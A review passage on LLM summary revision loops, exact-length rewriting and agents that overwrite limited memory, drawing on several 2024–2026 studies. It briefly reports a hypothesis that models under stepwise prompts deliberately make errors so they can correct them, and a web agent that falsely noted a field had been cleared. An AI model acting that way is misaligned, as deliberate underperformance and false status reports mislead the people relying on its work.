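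In the other example, about a cyberattack on the broadcaster TV5Monde, the annotators preferred the less dense version. To fit in a new sentence of 21 words, GPT-4 cut the rest of the summary from 61 words to 37. The new sentence covers the number of homes the network reaches, the French ministry that supplied the figure, and a partnership with the Wallonia-Brussels Federation. GPT-4 dropped the explanation that TV5Monde is a French-language television network. It also changed where the ISIS logos had appeared, from "some of" the network's social media accounts to "its social media".

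Adams and colleagues blame the awkward way GPT-4 merged the attack with the name of the director who confirmed it. The choice of content is also a problem. Naming the ministry and the federation raises entity density, while dropping "some of" does not lower it. The invented reviser had the same problem because it counted names instead of value.

### How much room came from planted padding

The plain GPT-4 summaries provide a rough baseline for separating real gains from the removal of padding. They averaged 8.5 entities in 70 tokens, and version 2 averaged 8.7 in 67. The first rewrite therefore brought the text to about where GPT-4 would have started if it had not been told to pad. By this estimate, 2.1 of the 5.7 entities gained over all four rewrites only made up for the padding.

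Version 5 still had 42 per cent more entities than the plain summary at nearly the same length. This part of the gain is more interesting because the plain prompt had already told GPT-4 to be very brief, which left less filler to remove. The increase in fusion suggests that much of the room for the extra entities came from compression. A little came from the growth in length after version 3, and some came from dropping details such as the damaged front wing. The averages do not show how much each contributed.

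The budget was also requested but not enforced, and the summaries varied in length more than the averages suggest. In the Grand Prix example, the versions range from 53 to 72 words, so none reaches the 80 words that the prompt set for the first. If the budget had been enforced, GPT-4 might have used the spare words for details that it dropped.

Adams and colleagues did not run a control in which GPT-4 rewrote its summaries repeatedly without a length budget. The plain summaries came from one request each, so they are a benchmark for density but not for the effects of repeated rewriting. It is therefore impossible to tell whether GPT-4 lost "Mercedes" and "13th place" because of the budget or because it rewrote the whole text.

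A simpler audit could use the summaries from the original experiment. Adams and colleagues released the 500 they judged and 5,000 more. Counting the entities that disappear between successive versions would show how often GPT-4 broke the instruction never to drop one, though not why it did so.

### One prompt or a chain of separate requests

Unlike most revision loops, Chain of Density gives GPT-4 the instructions for all five versions at the start, so GPT-4 can leave entities out of an early version to add later. The improvement may reflect the quality of the first draft more than skill in revising.

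Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* by having models draft, critique and refine summaries. The chained method used three separate requests, each including the result of the one before. The stepwise method asked for all three steps in one prompt. The researchers tested both methods on 100 pairs of a BBC news article and a requirement for the summary, such as a topic to cover or a format to use. GPT-4 then compared each summary with one it had written in response to a single ordinary request. GPT-4's own chain used that same summary as its draft.

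| GPT-4 summary | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise draft | 34 | 40 | 26 | 126 |
| Stepwise refined | 53 | 29 | 18 | 146 |
| Chained refined | 77 | 14 | 9 | 174 |
| Ordinary summary (for comparison) | | | | 113 |

The chained method won clearly. Two postgraduate students compared the refined summaries directly for 30 of the pairs and also favoured the chained method, although by a smaller margin for GPT-4 (14 wins, 8 ties and 8 losses).

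Sun and colleagues suggest that the stepwise prompt can produce "simulated refinement", in which a model makes errors on purpose so that it can correct them. Their best evidence comes from an older model, GPT-3.5. After refinement, its stepwise summaries won 12 comparisons and lost 75, which is no better than the 12 wins and 66 losses of the unrefined drafts in its chain. GPT-3.5's stepwise critiques also scored about twice as high as its chained ones for accuracy and coverage, yet they led to worse summaries. This would make sense if the model had deliberately introduced the faults that its stepwise critiques described.

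GPT-4's results fit the idea less well. Its stepwise drafts won 34 comparisons against the ordinary summaries and lost 26, so there is no sign that it weakened them. It is also hard to infer intention from scores, because a model that has to produce three texts in one answer might simply write a shorter and less careful draft.

The experiment also did not hold length constant, which complicates the result. After a single round of criticism, the chained GPT-4 summaries were 54 per cent longer than the ordinary ones they started from. The judge found them less likely to miss important information but more likely to include irrelevant material, with 42 losses and 19 wins on irrelevance. Some of the chain's advantage could disappear if both methods had the same word limit.

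The Chain of Density prompt explicitly calls for a first draft that is weaker than it could be. Sun and colleagues did not test that prompt, but their comparison gives a reason to rerun it as five separate requests, starting from the best draft GPT-4 can write.

### Later versions and tests

*Smarter Summaries w/ Finetuning GPT-3.5 and Chain of Density*, an undated tutorial for the Instructor software library, splits the prompt into separate requests. It keeps the padded first summary but follows it with three rewrites instead of four. A program sends back any rewrite with fewer than 60 tokens but sets no maximum, so summaries can grow. It also requires an entity density of at least 0.08, which is easy to meet because even the deliberately padded summaries in the original experiment averaged 0.089.

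The tutorial's protection against lost content is weaker still. The model must list any entities it left out of the new version, and the program rejects the version if the list isn't empty. No independent check compares the old and new versions, so if the model drops an entity and doesn't list it, the entity stays lost.

In one example from the tutorial, the first summary contains little information that revision could lose. It is about a boxing match between Manny Pacquiao and Floyd Mayweather, but most of its 80 words describe the article, including its tone. The final version has 78 words and includes the date, the venue and the $300 million at stake. It still contains unnecessary words, such as "indeed" and "worthy of their anticipation", which a reviser who was really short of space would presumably have cut first.

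On 20 test articles, GPT-4 reached an average density of 0.15 after three rewrites, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.12 in a single pass. Instructor then trained GPT-3.5 on 20 of the finished summaries. The trained model matched GPT-4's density in one pass and took 2.1 seconds instead of 49.5. A model can therefore learn to write dense summaries without repeatedly replacing old material with new. The rewriting loop may have been useful for producing the training examples, but a text's density doesn't show that its writer weighed one fact against another.

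The tutorial measures only density, speed and cost. Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech (2025), in *Chain of Summaries*, tested whether Chain of Density summaries contain what a user might want to know. They gave a model the summary alone, asked it questions about the original document, and scored its answers by how far their words overlapped with the correct ones. These are the scores on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions:

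| Model | Plain summary | Chain of Density | Chain of Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Chain of Density tied with a plain summary for GPT-4o-mini and did worse for the two small open models. On two other sets of questions, it scored below the plain summary with all three models, though some gaps were tiny. The comparison does not hold length constant, and models this small may struggle to follow such a long list of instructions. Still, none of the nine comparisons favoured Chain of Density, which suggests that packing in entities does not reliably make summaries more useful.

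In the method that Brach and colleagues propose, a model instead chooses new content by writing questions about the document, trying to answer them from the current summary, and revising the summary to cover a question it could not answer. After several rounds, the program keeps the version that does best on a separate set of questions, even if it is not the last one. The method measures a summary's value by whether it contains the answers to likely questions, which is closer to a reader's needs than the number of names.

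Ten rounds with one question each worked better than a single round with 50 questions. On TriviaQA, Llama scored 0.64 with ten rounds and 0.49 with one, and Qwen scored 0.58 and 0.39. Small revisions may be easier to get right, but the longer loop also gave the program ten versions to choose from instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision size.

The prompt for these revisions asks for a short summary but does not specify a length, and one published example shows what can result. A plain summary of an article on Sherlock Holmes has 53 words and ends with his influence on mystery literature and popular culture. The revised summary has 129 words. It adds facts such as his estimated year of birth but drops the sentence about his influence. The two summaries open almost identically, which suggests that the second was revised from the first. If so, this is rewriting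 loss in a text that more than doubled in length. The revised summary also wrongly names *The Hound of the Baskervilles* as the story in which Holmes returns after his death. Conan Doyle set that novel before Holmes's apparent death.

*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) comes closer to measuring what survives repeated summarising, although it does not test Chain of Density. It studies methods that summarise many documents about one event in repeated steps, and automatically measures how much of the important information each intermediate summary contains. The best intermediate summary contained significantly more than the final one, and also more than a summary written from all the documents at once. When the model summarised summaries, the text became more abstract at each level and often left out entities and numbers. When it worked through the documents one at a time, it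 found important information but later lost it as less important material came in.

The last version of a text is often not the best one, although picking the best intermediate version with hindsight somewhat exaggerates the loss, and longer summaries have an advantage on this measure. A loop that stores and tests its earlier versions, as Brach and colleagues do with their separate set of questions, can return to a better one.

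## Experiments on whether models can revise to an exact length

A length budget can force trade-offs only if the reviser keeps to it. No program checked the length of the Chain of Density summaries, which stayed near 70 tokens only on average. Researchers have since tested loops in which a program measures the length of each version and gives it to the model.

### Revising to within 10 per cent

In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Fabian Retkowski and Alexander Waibel had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, summarise video transcripts to a target length. A program measured each summary and triggered a revision if the length was more than 10 per cent off the target. For each revision, the model received the transcript, its latest summary and feedback on its length, but no earlier summaries.

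Retkowski and Waibel also tried sampling, in which the model writes three versions per round and the program keeps the one closest to the target. These are the percentages of summaries that ended up within 10 per cent of the target:

| Procedure | 50 words | 100 words | 150 words | 200 words | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 79.9 | 83.6 | 56.0 | 27.5 | 0.7 |
| One revision | 97.5 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 8.6 |
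| Five revisions | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 92.8 | 63.3 |
| One revision, three samples per round | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 87.8 | 26.9 |
| Five revisions, three samples per round | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 88.8 |

Some of this improvement could come from having more attempts, regardless of the feedback. Comparing procedures that produce at most six summaries gives a rough check. For the 200-word target, choosing the best of six first drafts gave 68.8 per cent compliance, while one draft followed by up to five revisions gave 92.8 per cent. For the 50-token target, the figures were 4.2 and 63.3 per cent. Extra drafts help little when almost none comes near the target, whereas a revision can move towards it.

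The high scores are weaker evidence that Llama can cut text, because its first drafts for the 200-word target averaged 170 words and many of the revisions had to add material. The loop did worst on the 50-token target, where first drafts averaged 136 tokens and had to be cut by more than half. Part of the difficulty was that this target was set in tokens. When Retkowski and Waibel asked for 40 words instead, which is about the same length, the share of first drafts within the token limit rose from 0.8 to 51.8 per cent.

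Llama also met sentence limits almost perfectly, but partly by writing longer sentences when it was allowed fewer of them. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while the sentences in its eight-sentence summaries averaged 22.

Retkowski and Waibel conclude that controlling the length did not harm the summaries. On news articles, where the target was the length of a human-written summary, the word overlap with that summary was 30.4 before revision and 30.2 after one round. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the revised summaries to the uncontrolled ones 50.8 per cent of the time. The comparison included only the 100 pairs in each setting that differed least in length. This stopped GPT-4o from favouring summaries for being longer, but it also left out the summaries that revision had shortened most.

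A third measure, perplexity, is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. It stayed at 14.1 for 50-word summaries but rose from 27.4 to 31.3 for 150-character summaries. The increase may reflect denser or more awkward wording under the tightest limit. None of the three measures tracks individual facts from one version to the next.

### Exact word counts with required phrases

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, set a much stricter test. They took 480 writing prompts with human-written answers of 10 to 500 words and required each model's answer to have exactly as many words as the human one. The answer also had to include three to five content anchors, taken in advance from the prompt and the human answer.

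After each failed draft, a program reported the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing anchors. The model then wrote a new version, with the earlier drafts and reports still in its context. The loop stopped when a draft met every requirement, or after eight revisions. The table gives the percentage of cases that nine of the 19 models had solved by each stage:

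| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 34.9 | 69.3 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
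| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The 19 models solved 42.2 per cent of cases on average, but five solved at least 79 per cent and eleven solved 30 per cent or fewer. The best commercial models can therefore keep to an exact length if a program counts the words and they have several attempts, though a maximum length would be easier to meet.

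More attempts seldom helped the weaker models succeed. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed revision loops from six open models for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, while 19 ran out of space in the model's context window.

Requiring an exact length can also make strong models lose facts, because every correction is another full rewrite. Judging by the success rates, GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 2.2 revisions per case. If a text goes through 20 rounds of criticism and each round requires two further rewrites to restore the length, the text is rewritten 60 times instead of 20. A fact with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite would then have a 55 per cent chance of surviving all 60, compared with 82 per cent for 20. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a draft that starts at the right length should need fewer corrections, and small corrections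 may disturb less of the text. Still, a length cap or a tolerance of a few words would avoid many of these rewrites.

Some models might do well only because their first drafts are easier to correct. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other open models identical drafts for 240 cases. Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher in every comparison. With drafts by GLM-4 9B, for example, Llama solved 85.4 per cent of cases and GLM-4 solved 8.3 per cent. Correcting length is therefore partly a separate skill from drafting, and an engineer could assign the two jobs to different models.

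The program's message format also affects the results. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.0 per cent of cases with its own chat format but 47.7 per cent with a plain text format.

### Requested and actual changes

Jiang and colleagues studied single corrections by keeping a draft fixed and changing only the target length. They told ten models to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words, and recorded how much the word count changed. A response curve plots the median actual change against the requested change. If a model always made the requested change, its curve would be a straight diagonal line.

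Let $d_t$ be the error after $t$ revisions, meaning the current word count minus the target, and let $a_t$ be the change in word count that the model makes next. The new error is

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t.$$

For example, suppose a draft has 70 words and the target is 60, so the program requests a change of −10:

| Actual change | New length | New error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 60 | 0 | Exact correction |
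| −4 | 66 | +6 | Too small a cut |
| 0 | 70 | +10 | No change in length |
| −25 | 45 | −15 | Right direction, but a larger error |

If a model always changed a draft's length by $k$ times the requested amount, each round would multiply the error by $1-k$. With $k = 0.4$, a draft that started 10 words too long would be 6 words too long after one round and 3.6 after two. With $k = 0$, it would stay 10 words too long. With $k = 2.5$, it would be 15 words too short after one round and 22.5 too long after two. Real models respond less regularly, but the calculation shows why repeated revision can fail even when the feedback is perfect.

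The experiment included two base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no instruction tuning (further training in following instructions). Both had a median response near zero across a range of requests to delete words. This resembles the tendency of people and models to neglect deletion in other tasks, but a base model might also just be copying the draft in its prompt.

Instruction tuning changed the two models differently. These percentages cover requests to add as well as requests to delete:

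| Model | Changed length in the right direction | Made the error larger | Left the word count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.1 | 21.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1 | 47.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 47.4 | 14.2 | 49.8 |

The rows add up to more than 100 because an edit can go in the right direction and still overshoot. The tuned Llama model responded to most requests. The tuned Qwen model made far fewer harmful edits than its base version, but it left the word count unchanged half the time.

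Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3 32B, the largest in its series, could cut too much when told to delete and add too little when told to add. For a length budget, cutting too much is more worrying because it can remove content that would have fitted. Another large Qwen model, 30B-A3B, had a median change of zero for every request between deleting 10 words and adding 20.

A good response curve doesn't guarantee success either. Gemma 2 9B stayed fairly close to the diagonal in both directions but solved only 29.6 per cent of the exact-length cases. A median can be right even when individual edits miss by several words, and any miss counted as a failure.

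The curves predicted models' edits in full revision loops only modestly well. Predicting each edit from the model's own curve gave an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a curve shared by all models. But for six of the nine models tested, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

### Loops that repeat the same draft

Across all 19 models, 5,272 of the exact-length loops failed. In 84.8 per cent of these, at least one draft matched an earlier one character for character. The final three drafts were identical in 55.4 per cent of the failed loops, and another 13.6 per cent ended in a repeating cycle of two to four drafts.

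These texts had a length target, unlike the abstracts in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, and they often stopped changing at the wrong length or without a required phrase. A program that ends the loop once the text stops changing would accept these failures as finished.

Repeated drafts also predict later failure. Jiang and colleagues studied loops that had not succeeded after four revisions, adjusting for differences such as the remaining error and the number of missing anchors. They estimated that the odds of later success were about one twentieth as high for a loop whose drafts had all been repeats as for a loop with no repeats. This association doesn't show that repeating a draft causes the failure.

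Jiang and colleagues tested whether the earlier dialogue keeps a model stuck by continuing the same repeated drafts both with the full dialogue and with only the task, the current draft and the latest report. They used 83 drafts from Llama 3.1 8B that were too long and 120 from GLM-4 9B that were too short.

Removing the history made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM-4. It had a smaller effect on final success, which rose from 9 to 18 of the 83 Llama cases and from 4 to 10 of the 120 GLM-4 cases. The evidence for Llama's gain in final success is borderline, because one statistical test excluded a zero effect and another did not.

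The effect also depended on the model and task. In tests with other requirements, such as placing given words at the ends of sentences, removing the history sometimes made models repeat themselves more. Deleting the history is easy to try when a loop gets stuck, but switching to a better reviser would probably help more. Retkowski and Waibel's loop never included the history, which may have helped it keep improving, though it also had an easier target.

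### What the required phrases show

The anchors prevent a model from reaching the right length with unrelated text, but they protect very little of the content. The median case has four anchors, and 94.6 per cent of all anchors are single words. If the anchors for the Mill Street paragraph had been "sales", "traffic" and "survey", the final version would have passed despite losing the sentence about the council's decision.

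The program also lists any missing anchors for the model, so the model can keep them without judging what matters. A harder test would hide the list and check afterwards whether the model kept the most important points.

Jiang and colleagues applied stricter checks to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3.7 Plus. When they also required the text to keep every named entity the check covered, Llama's success rate fell only from 88.1 to 85.2 per cent, but Qwen's fell from 42.9 to 31.3. About 27 per cent of the Qwen texts that had first counted as successful were therefore missing at least one entity, compared with 3 per cent of Llama's. Two models can meet a length limit and include a short list of required words while differing considerably in what else they keep.

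Llama's success rate fell to 42.1 per cent when Jiang and colleagues also excluded texts whose automatic score for contradictions between neighbouring sentences had increased. This drop is less alarming than it looks because the check counts any increase, however small. If the score only varied at random, about half the texts would fail, which is close to what happened.

The experiment also has no critic asking for new content. It tests whether a model can restore a given length while keeping a few words, which a fixed budget requires, but not whether the model can choose which of two facts to include when only one fits.

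### Translations that have to fit the time available

Dubbing limits the length of a translation because the translated speech has to fit the time the original speaker takes. Subtitles have limits on line length and reading speed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Babel*, built a subtitle translator with a tool that checks such limits. Their overall score combines seven qualities, including accuracy, weighted at 30 per cent, and technical errors such as overlong lines, weighted at 6 per cent, so it can't show how much meaning a shorter translation loses.

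In *HOMURA*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured length and meaning separately. They collected 1,000 short segments of speech from Chinese videos and set a syllable budget for each translation, since the number of syllables closely predicts speaking time. An English translation had to use between 0.8 and 0.9 syllables for each Chinese syllable. To check the meaning, they translated the English back into Chinese and used a program to test whether it kept all the core events in the original.

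They compared several ways of prompting GPT-5, which dates from 2025, with a smaller model that they had trained to keep to the budget:

| Method, Chinese to English | Within budget (%) | Syllables per Chinese syllable | All core events kept (%) | Estimated translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no limit | 23.2 | 1.33 | 94.7 | 0.746 |
| GPT-5, prompt asking for brevity | 53.6 | 0.94 | 92.8 | 0.705 |
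| GPT-5, translate and then shorten | 78.6 | 0.83 | 91.7 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained for the budget | 89.6 | 0.85 | 92.5 | 0.701 |

GPT-5's shortened translations used 37 per cent fewer syllables than its unrestricted ones, yet the share that kept all core events fell by only three percentage points. This suggests that most of the reduction came from cutting slack and compressing the wording. But the check for core events covers mainly nouns, names and numbers, so it could easily miss the loss of a word such as "perhaps". The automatic estimate of translation quality, which covers fluency as well as accuracy, fell from 0.746 to 0.690. In German it fell further, from 0.681 to 0.514.

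As in the word-count experiments, whether a separate shortening step helps depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 met the English budget in 46.1 per cent of cases when the prompt asked for brevity, but in only 38.3 per cent when it translated first and then shortened.

Cui and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller model for tighter English budgets, which show how the cost of cutting changes:

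| Target ratio of English to Chinese syllables | Actual ratio | All core events kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.56 | 85.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.48 | 81.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.56 | 81.9 |

As the ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.56, the share of complete translations dropped by about 2.3 percentage points for each reduction of 0.1. From 0.56 to 0.48, it dropped by about 5.1 points per 0.1. By this rough measure, cutting a syllable reduced completeness more than twice as much in the lower range.

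Cui and colleagues place the practical limit for Chinese-to-English translation at a ratio of about 0.49, though they tested only one language pair and one training method. The model trained for a ratio below that limit, 0.3 to 0.4, produced translations as long as those of the model trained for 0.5 to 0.6, and fewer of its translations kept all the core events.

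## Experiments on agents that rewrite a memory of limited size

In the exact-length experiments, no new material arrived between versions. An agent that takes notes on a long input reads it in pieces, and after each piece it replaces its notes with a new version of limited size. Because the agent has to stay within the limit as new evidence arrives, this loop tests trading more directly than a single summary does.

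This setup also makes losses easier to detect. The agent doesn't normally see earlier pieces of the text again, so it can't recover a fact that it leaves out when it overwrites its memory. Researchers can find the loss by asking a question that depends on that fact.

### One page of notes for a document of any length

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEMAGENT*, had two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, answer questions about long documents in this way. A program cut each document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. For each chunk $c_k$, the model received the question $q$, the chunk and its previous notes $m_{k-1}$, and wrote new notes:

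$$m_k = R_\theta(q, c_k, m_{k-1}).$$

The program cut off the notes at 1,024 tokens. After the last chunk, the model answered the question from its notes alone. Every prompt included the question, so the model could judge a fact by whether it might help with the answer, a more definite standard than most revisers of prose have.

Yu and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. Only the final answer counted. For each training question, the procedure was as follows:

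1. The model reads the document 16 times, with some randomness, and writes a different series of notes each time.
2. A program gives each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtracts the average of the 16 scores.
3. The program applies the result to every version of the notes in that attempt, as well as to the answer.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, so the average is 0.25. Every version of the notes in a successful attempt receives a score of 0.75, and every version in a failed attempt receives −0.25. Good and bad notes within one attempt get the same score, and the model isn't told which fact it should have kept. But over thousands of questions, notes that kept the necessary facts appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. The model learns to keep a fact only if losing it tends to change the answer. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong,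 every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The test documents mixed a few encyclopedia paragraphs that contained the answer with many that did not. These are the percentages of questions that the 14B model answered correctly, with 128 questions at each length:

| Document length (tokens) | Approximate number of rewrites | With trained note-taking | Original model, no notes |
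|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2 | 80.5 | 75.0 |
| 56,000 | 12 | 83.6 | 54.7 |
| 224,000 | 45 | 77.3 | 21.9 |
| 896,000 | 180 | 75.8 | 2.3 |
| 3,500,000 | 700 | 71.1 | Not tested |

The original model could take in only 120,000 tokens, so the last column understates what a model with a larger context window could do. The more relevant result is that accuracy fell by only nine points between 2 rewrites and 700, although no training document had required more than about 12 rewrites. Without training, the same note-taking procedure still beat the original models, but its accuracy fell substantially as documents got longer.

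Yu and colleagues also varied where the necessary facts appeared. In the hardest arrangement for an overwrite memory, one group of facts came at the very start and the other at the very end, so the model had to keep the first group through every rewrite in between. The 14B model did no worse on these documents than on documents in random order, and at 448,000 tokens it scored higher, at 85.9 per cent against 79.7.

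That figure allows a rough estimate of the loss per rewrite. A document of 448,000 tokens requires about 90 rewrites. If every wrong answer came from losing the early facts and no right answer was a guess, those facts survived each rewrite with a probability of about 99.8 per cent, or 99.7 per cent for the 7B model. A model can therefore rewrite its notes many times with very little loss each time, at least when it has been trained for the task and is given the question beforehand.

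The budget was probably not tight, though, since the answer usually depended on a few short facts and 1,024 tokens is enough for several paragraphs. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens lowered the 14B model's average accuracy on a separate set of five question-answering tests from 51.0 to 48.5 per cent, and the 7B model's from 48.2 to 45.3. These runs also used smaller chunks to keep the total prompt length constant, so the model had to rewrite its notes about two and a half times as often. Still, there is no sign that a larger budget helped much.

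### How a full page of notes fails

Two of the failures that Yu and colleagues describe happened when the notes filled up. One question asked for the headquarters of the company where the Indian singer Sachin Warrier had been a software engineer. By the 60th rewrite, the model was filling its notes with the headquarters of unrelated companies, including a Canadian pizza chain. At the 289th, it read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai and recorded this. In the next version, it moved the entry to the end of the notes, where the length limit cut it off before the word "Mumbai".

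The notes listed a second pizza chain twice, but the program cut the only useful entry because it came last. The length limit forced the cut, and the model did not choose what to lose. The model later merged what was left of that entry with another and recorded that Tata's headquarters were in Faridabad. When it then read that Warrier had worked for Tata, it answered Faridabad.

In the other case, the model misjudged the relevance of a fact for an understandable reason. The question asked for the younger brother of a guest star in an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. At the 143rd rewrite, the model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of the actor Bill Murray. It decided that this was not directly relevant and kept a note about the younger brother of a racing driver. At the 215th rewrite, it learned that Doyle-Murray was the guest star, but it had no record of his brother.

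Deciding what to keep in a limited memory is harder than the online knapsack problem, where each item's value is known on arrival. The fact about Bill Murray had no apparent value until a second fact made it useful.

### Overwriting notes compared with adding to them

An append-only memory avoids rewriting. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an overwritten memory in agents that use websites. The agents were based on the open models Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B, and worked on copies of a shopping site, its administration pages, a discussion forum and a map service. At each step, an agent read the current page, chose an action and wrote a note of up to 1,024 tokens. In the overwrite version, modelled on MemAgent, each note replaced the previous one. In the append-only version, a program added each note to the earlier ones.

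Both versions trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the task. These are the percentages of tasks they completed, averaged over five runs:

| Memory | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Record of past reasoning and actions | 28.35 | 44.57 |
| Overwrite | 32.76 | 46.77 |
| Append-only | 36.85 | 48.82 |

The append-only agents did better at both model sizes, but the evidence is much stronger for the 9B model. With the 27B model, the gap of 2.05 points is smaller than the variation of 3.18 points that Savadikar and colleagues report for the overwrite agent. With the 9B model, the advantage came largely from the forum, where appending raised the success rate from 44.71 to 61.18 per cent. On the shopping site, the two agents performed almost equally.

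### How quickly error messages disappeared

Savadikar and colleagues also followed one kind of content from note to note. Sometimes an agent tried an action that its browser did not support, such as "clear" to empty a text field, and received an error message. They measured how often this message was still in the overwritten notes one to five steps later. The second row of figures shows what would happen if 30 per cent of the messages survived each rewrite:

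| Steps after the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that still had the message (%) | 100 | 25.6 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Constant survival rate of 30 per cent (%) | 100 | 30 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The rate of 30 per cent was chosen to make the first and last columns agree, but the middle columns are also fairly close. The simple $p^k$ model works quite well for this kind of content, with a much lower $p$ than in the theoretical examples. At 30 per cent, one further rewrite loses most messages, whereas at the 99.7 per cent estimated for MemAgent's 7B model, half the facts would remain after about 230 rewrites.

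The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and training, so no single cause can explain this gap, but the reward is plausibly part of it. When a model loses a fact that the question depends on, its answer is usually wrong. An agent that forgets an error message may waste a few steps and still complete the task. Training then rewards everything the agent did, including writing the notes that dropped the message.

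Dropping the message seems to have harmed the overwrite agent, which suggests that the agent still needed it. After a first rejection, the overwrite agent tried the same invalid action another 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the append-only agent. It repeated the action six or more times in 15.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.3 per cent. The difference between the averages is modest, so most of the harm seems to come from a minority of cases in which the agent got stuck.

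In one such case, both agents tried "clear", received the error and recorded it. The overwrite agent then tried the action again and replaced its note of the error with a false report that the field had been cleared. It tried "clear" eight times in total and needed 24 steps to finish, while the append-only agent needed nine.

### The reviewer who disappeared

The overwrite agent also lost facts that the task required. One task asked for the names of customers whose reviews of a product mentioned good fingerprint resistance. There were two, Rachel and T. Gannon, but their reviews were too far apart on the page to appear on the screen together. Both agents recorded Rachel when they reached her review. When the overwrite agent scrolled down to T. Gannon's review, it wrote a new note that left Rachel out and named only T. Gannon in its answer. The append-only agent had both names in separate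 notes and answered correctly.

In another task, the overwrite agent correctly noted that the most recent cancelled order was from 23 May. A later version of its notes contained only older orders, and the agent reported one from April. Savadikar and colleagues presented these cases as examples and did not measure how common they were.

Neither loss seems to have made room for something more valuable. The task required both T. Gannon's name and the name it replaced, and "Rachel" takes up only a token or two. There were many better things to cut if space was short.

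The append-only agent also left facts out of its newer notes, so appending did not make the model better at carrying facts forward. In one task, the agent had to upvote all three of a user's photographs in one part of the forum. It listed all three at first, but two steps later its latest note no longer named the third. Its earlier notes still named it, so the agent took the title from them, searched for the photograph and completed the task.

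### Was the limit too small?

Savadikar and colleagues argue that overwriting fails because the skill is hard to learn, not because the memory is too small. In principle, an agent that overwrites its memory can keep anything worth keeping, but it has to copy each fact correctly at every step, and it learns only from whether the whole task succeeded.

In one experiment, the 9B model received improved worked examples of cumulative notes. One model wrote each example, and a second model judged it and sent it back if it had dropped anything a later step might need. The judge considered brevity only after accuracy and completeness. With these examples, the overwrite agent's success rate rose from 32.76 to 35.59 per cent, closing about two thirds of the gap to the append-only agent. The remaining difference of 1.26 points is within the variation between runs.

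This is good evidence for their explanation, because better examples helped without a larger budget. The improved notes may have been longer, since they had separate parts for lasting facts and the current situation, but that would mean the earlier notes had left room unused.

The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of capacity, though. At step 30, the append-only agent's prompt had about 7,400 tokens and the overwrite agent's had 4,000. If the prompts were otherwise similar, the append-only agent's notes had at least 3,400 tokens, more than three times what the overwrite agent could store. To separate the two explanations fully, researchers would need to give an overwrite memory the same space as an append-only one, or limit the total length of the append-only one.

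Rewriting loss still explains the lost reviewer's name and the forgotten error messages better than the length limit does. Both were very short, and the agent lost them within a few steps. A larger limit would not have helped, because the agent failed to copy a name from one note to the next.

Keeping every note makes the prompt grow with each step, and Savadikar and colleagues expect that much longer tasks would require some way of selecting or merging notes. At 30 steps, length was not yet close to being a problem, since even a full record of every page would have taken only 90,000 tokens. Outdated and mistaken notes also stay in the prompt. In the photograph task, the append-only agent recorded for several steps that it still had to upvote a picture it had already upvoted.

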